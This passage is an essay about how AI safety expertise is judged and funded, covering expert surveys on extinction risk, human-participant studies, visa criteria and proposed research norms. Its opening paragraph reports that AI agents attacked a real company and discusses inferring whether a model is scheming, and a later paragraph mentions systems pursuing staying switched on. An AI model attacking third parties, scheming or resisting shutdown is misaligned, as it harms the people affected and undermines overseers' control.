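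Part of the criticism, that models do alarming things only in scenarios invented by researchers, is no longer plausible, because OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. But the attack alone doesn't show what the agents were trying to achieve. Researchers have to infer that from what a model writes and does, much as Terrace had to infer from the chimpanzee Nim's signs whether he was using language. A researcher who expects to find a model scheming therefore still needs someone without that expectation to check the transcript.

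### Does knowing machine learning make someone an expert on extinction?

Journalists and politicians who want an expert on AI risk usually ask a machine-learning researcher. These researchers can answer part of the question because they know how developers train models, what the models get wrong, and which promised advances look hard. But estimating the chance of extinction also requires judging whether a very capable system would resist control, whether it could kill everyone, and how governments and companies would respond. People who know about strategy, institutions, biology or security may be better at judging these.

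Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that many haven't studied the arguments for existential risk closely. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. This claim has been central to the case for existential risk for many years. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

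The experts who were least worried also knew the fewest of these ideas. Learning about the ideas might make them worry more, but the pattern could also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject. Somebody can also understand an idea without knowing its name, and an astronomer doesn't need to master the vocabulary of astrology before rejecting it. Familiarity with the field's terms shows that a person has met its arguments, but not whether those arguments are good.

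The results of an expert survey depend on who counts as an expert. Katja Grace's survey, which found a median estimate of at least 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, went to people who had published at leading AI venues. This produced a large sample of people whose expertise is mostly in subjects other than existential risk. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is instead based on 17 long interviews with people in the safety field. They can explain what the field believes, but most of them presumably joined it because they were worried about AI risk.

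Bo and colleagues let experts identify themselves, surveying 93 people who said they worked on AI safety or ethics, a third of them mainly technical. The survey covered four dangers, including human extinction. Respondents ranked extinction among the higher risks but considered it less imminent than biased decisions or the loss of human skills. Technical, governance and social researchers broadly agreed about severity, which is weak evidence against the worry that training determines belief. But Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a single conference on safe and ethical AI, which computer scientists who dismiss the topic would have had little reason to attend.

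None of these groups should be treated as the only experts. A politician who wants to know how quickly models are improving should ask people who build and test them. If she wants to know whether to believe an estimate like 5%, she would learn more from hearing two well-informed people disagree about the reasoning behind it.

### Who looks fundable?

Suppose the debate applicant has two conference papers and has never posted on LessWrong. A reviewer at a public agency can see that other scientists accepted her papers, but an evaluator for Lightcone Commons may know several rival applicants from the forums and nothing about her. Now suppose she is just as good at research but has no papers and has instead written a series of admired posts on debate. The evaluator may have already read the posts, but the agency's reviewer has no established way to give her credit for them.

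Methods also affect recognition, and hers is at a disadvantage because it depends on lay judges and physicians. Bo and colleagues, who also interviewed 17 researchers, found that experts in every discipline valued research with human participants more than their disciplines practised it. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to such research (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of money (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8).

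Studies involving people can cost far more than computational ones. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. The applicant's $15,000 for judges and physicians is modest by comparison, but it is nearly a fifth of her grant. Interviewees who worked on health also reported trouble reaching medical specialists at all.

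Preferences about research methods matter as well as money. Survey respondents rated how useful they found studies with human participants compared with methods such as automated tests. For a serious danger that exists now, social researchers rated the human studies 0.74 points higher. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers, and another 0.33 points weaker for future dangers. These estimates imply that a technical researcher would rate human studies only 0.09 points higher for a danger like extinction, so the applicant would have to persuade such a reviewer that her judges are worth paying for.

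Some doubts about research with human participants are fair. Several interviewees thought existing experiments were badly designed, and companies update their models so often that a slow study may describe a system nobody uses any more. Other obstacles have little to do with quality. Supervisors had discouraged some junior researchers from doing human studies. One student planned to include the work they cared about in a doctorate that still looked like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

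Independent researchers also have no ethics board to approve experiments on people. Universities have these boards, but many nonprofits and companies don't. A policy manager at one nonprofit gets around this by funding fellowships for university students. The applicant could look for a professor willing to act as a partner, but she would still depend on the academic system.

Bo and colleagues also think that calls for proposals worded around technical topics, such as the Alignment Project's, discourage people from proposing human studies. That may be true in general, but debate needs a human judge, and one of its inventors was chief scientist at the institute that ran the fund. An interviewee who reviews grants had also seen funders become more open to social research. Bo and colleagues all have experience of human studies, and the people who agreed to an interview were probably sympathetic,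 so the study may overstate how much the field wants this work.

### What a visa officer accepts

Immigration officials need documentary evidence of expertise, which favours academic forms of recognition. The American O-1A visa is for people with extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. An applicant without a major international award must meet at least three of eight criteria. These cover smaller prizes, membership of selective associations, press coverage, judging other people's work, original contributions of major significance, scholarly articles, an essential role at a distinguished organisation, and high pay.

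A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company may meet three of the O-1 visa criteria through salary, role and publications. An independent researcher who has $50,000 left after her research costs will not meet the criterion for high pay. She could offer her conference papers and her work as a peer reviewer, and ask well-known scientists to write that her contributions matter. Presenting a popular LessWrong post as a scholarly article would be much riskier. She also can't file the O-1 petition herself, so she needs an American employer or agent to do it.

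Most applicants for Britain's Global Talent visa need an endorsement from an approved body, such as the Royal Society, unless they have won a qualifying prize. An academic appointment or a recognised fellowship can make the endorsement easier to get.

Besides providing feedback, peer review can help a researcher get a visa if she needs to move to Berkeley or London. She might reasonably spend three months getting a paper into a conference even if everyone in her field has already read the preprint. Researchers from countries such as India or Nigeria often need to do this, unlike citizens of the United States or Britain.

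### Would stricter norms help outsiders?

If people could check research more easily, they would have less need to ask who wrote it. In July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie 2026) proposed eight duties for researchers in the field. Seven are to publish their plans, data and code; report failures and conflicts of interest; claim no more than the evidence supports; have an independent team try to break major results; maintain their data so that others can use it; invite hostile testing; and keep a running list of what they don't know. The eighth differs between two of the paper's tables. In one, it is to separate conjecture from fact, and in the other, it is to say which decisions a result can support.

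The requirements are stricter for stronger claims. Someone exploring an idea mainly has to label her guesses as guesses, list her uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. If she claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe or deception, she needs an independent replication or an attempt by others to make it fail. Dangerous or commercially sensitive material can stay private, as long as a committee records what it is withholding and why.

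Navaie argues that the field badly needs this, but the evidence so far is slight. He examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations properly, four tested worst cases, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small, and he did all the coding himself. The lack of independent checks is also weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because a paper normally appears before anyone outside the team has had a chance to repeat the work. What other researchers did in the two years after publication would be more informative.

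Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the proposed duties. He writes that independent verification was near zero in every group, but in his own table he gives partial credit to three of the four groups. A second person scored three of the papers and mostly agreed with him, which suggests that other people can apply the duties. It doesn't show that research that follows them is more reliable, which Navaie says still needs testing.

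The norms would help the debate applicant because a grantmaker who had never heard of her could see that she had announced her plan in advance, published the failures, and let a stranger rerun the debates. That is better evidence than an enthusiastic phone call from a mentor. The norms would do less for a theorist with no experiment to repeat. A funder also couldn't use them to judge whether a reliable result has anything to do with extinction.

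If she claimed that debate makes deception less dangerous, a second team would have to hire judges and physicians and train new debaters to check the claim, which would cost roughly $25,000. That is half of the $50,000 she has left after her own research costs, but a company could easily afford it. Navaie recognises that his rules could entrench rich institutions, and he wants funders to set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for independent checks. Even 5% of the $1.78 billion that private funders look set to commit in 2026 would be $89 million, enough for more than 3,500 replications of this size, which is far more than the field has people to carry out.

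Keeping sensitive models private could restore the influence of established personal networks. Navaie would allow researchers to share such models only with "vetted" outsiders. If those doing the vetting choose people they know, unknown researchers will be able to read that a check took place but not take part in one. Navaie also proposes public computing credits for replications, which would give unknown researchers a way to build a reputation by testing other people's claims.

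He suggests that a funder or conference try the rules on one group of projects and compare it with a group under the usual arrangements. He would check whether results hold up and whether authors correct their errors. A funder could also record how many successful applicants in each group had no contacts in the field when they applied.
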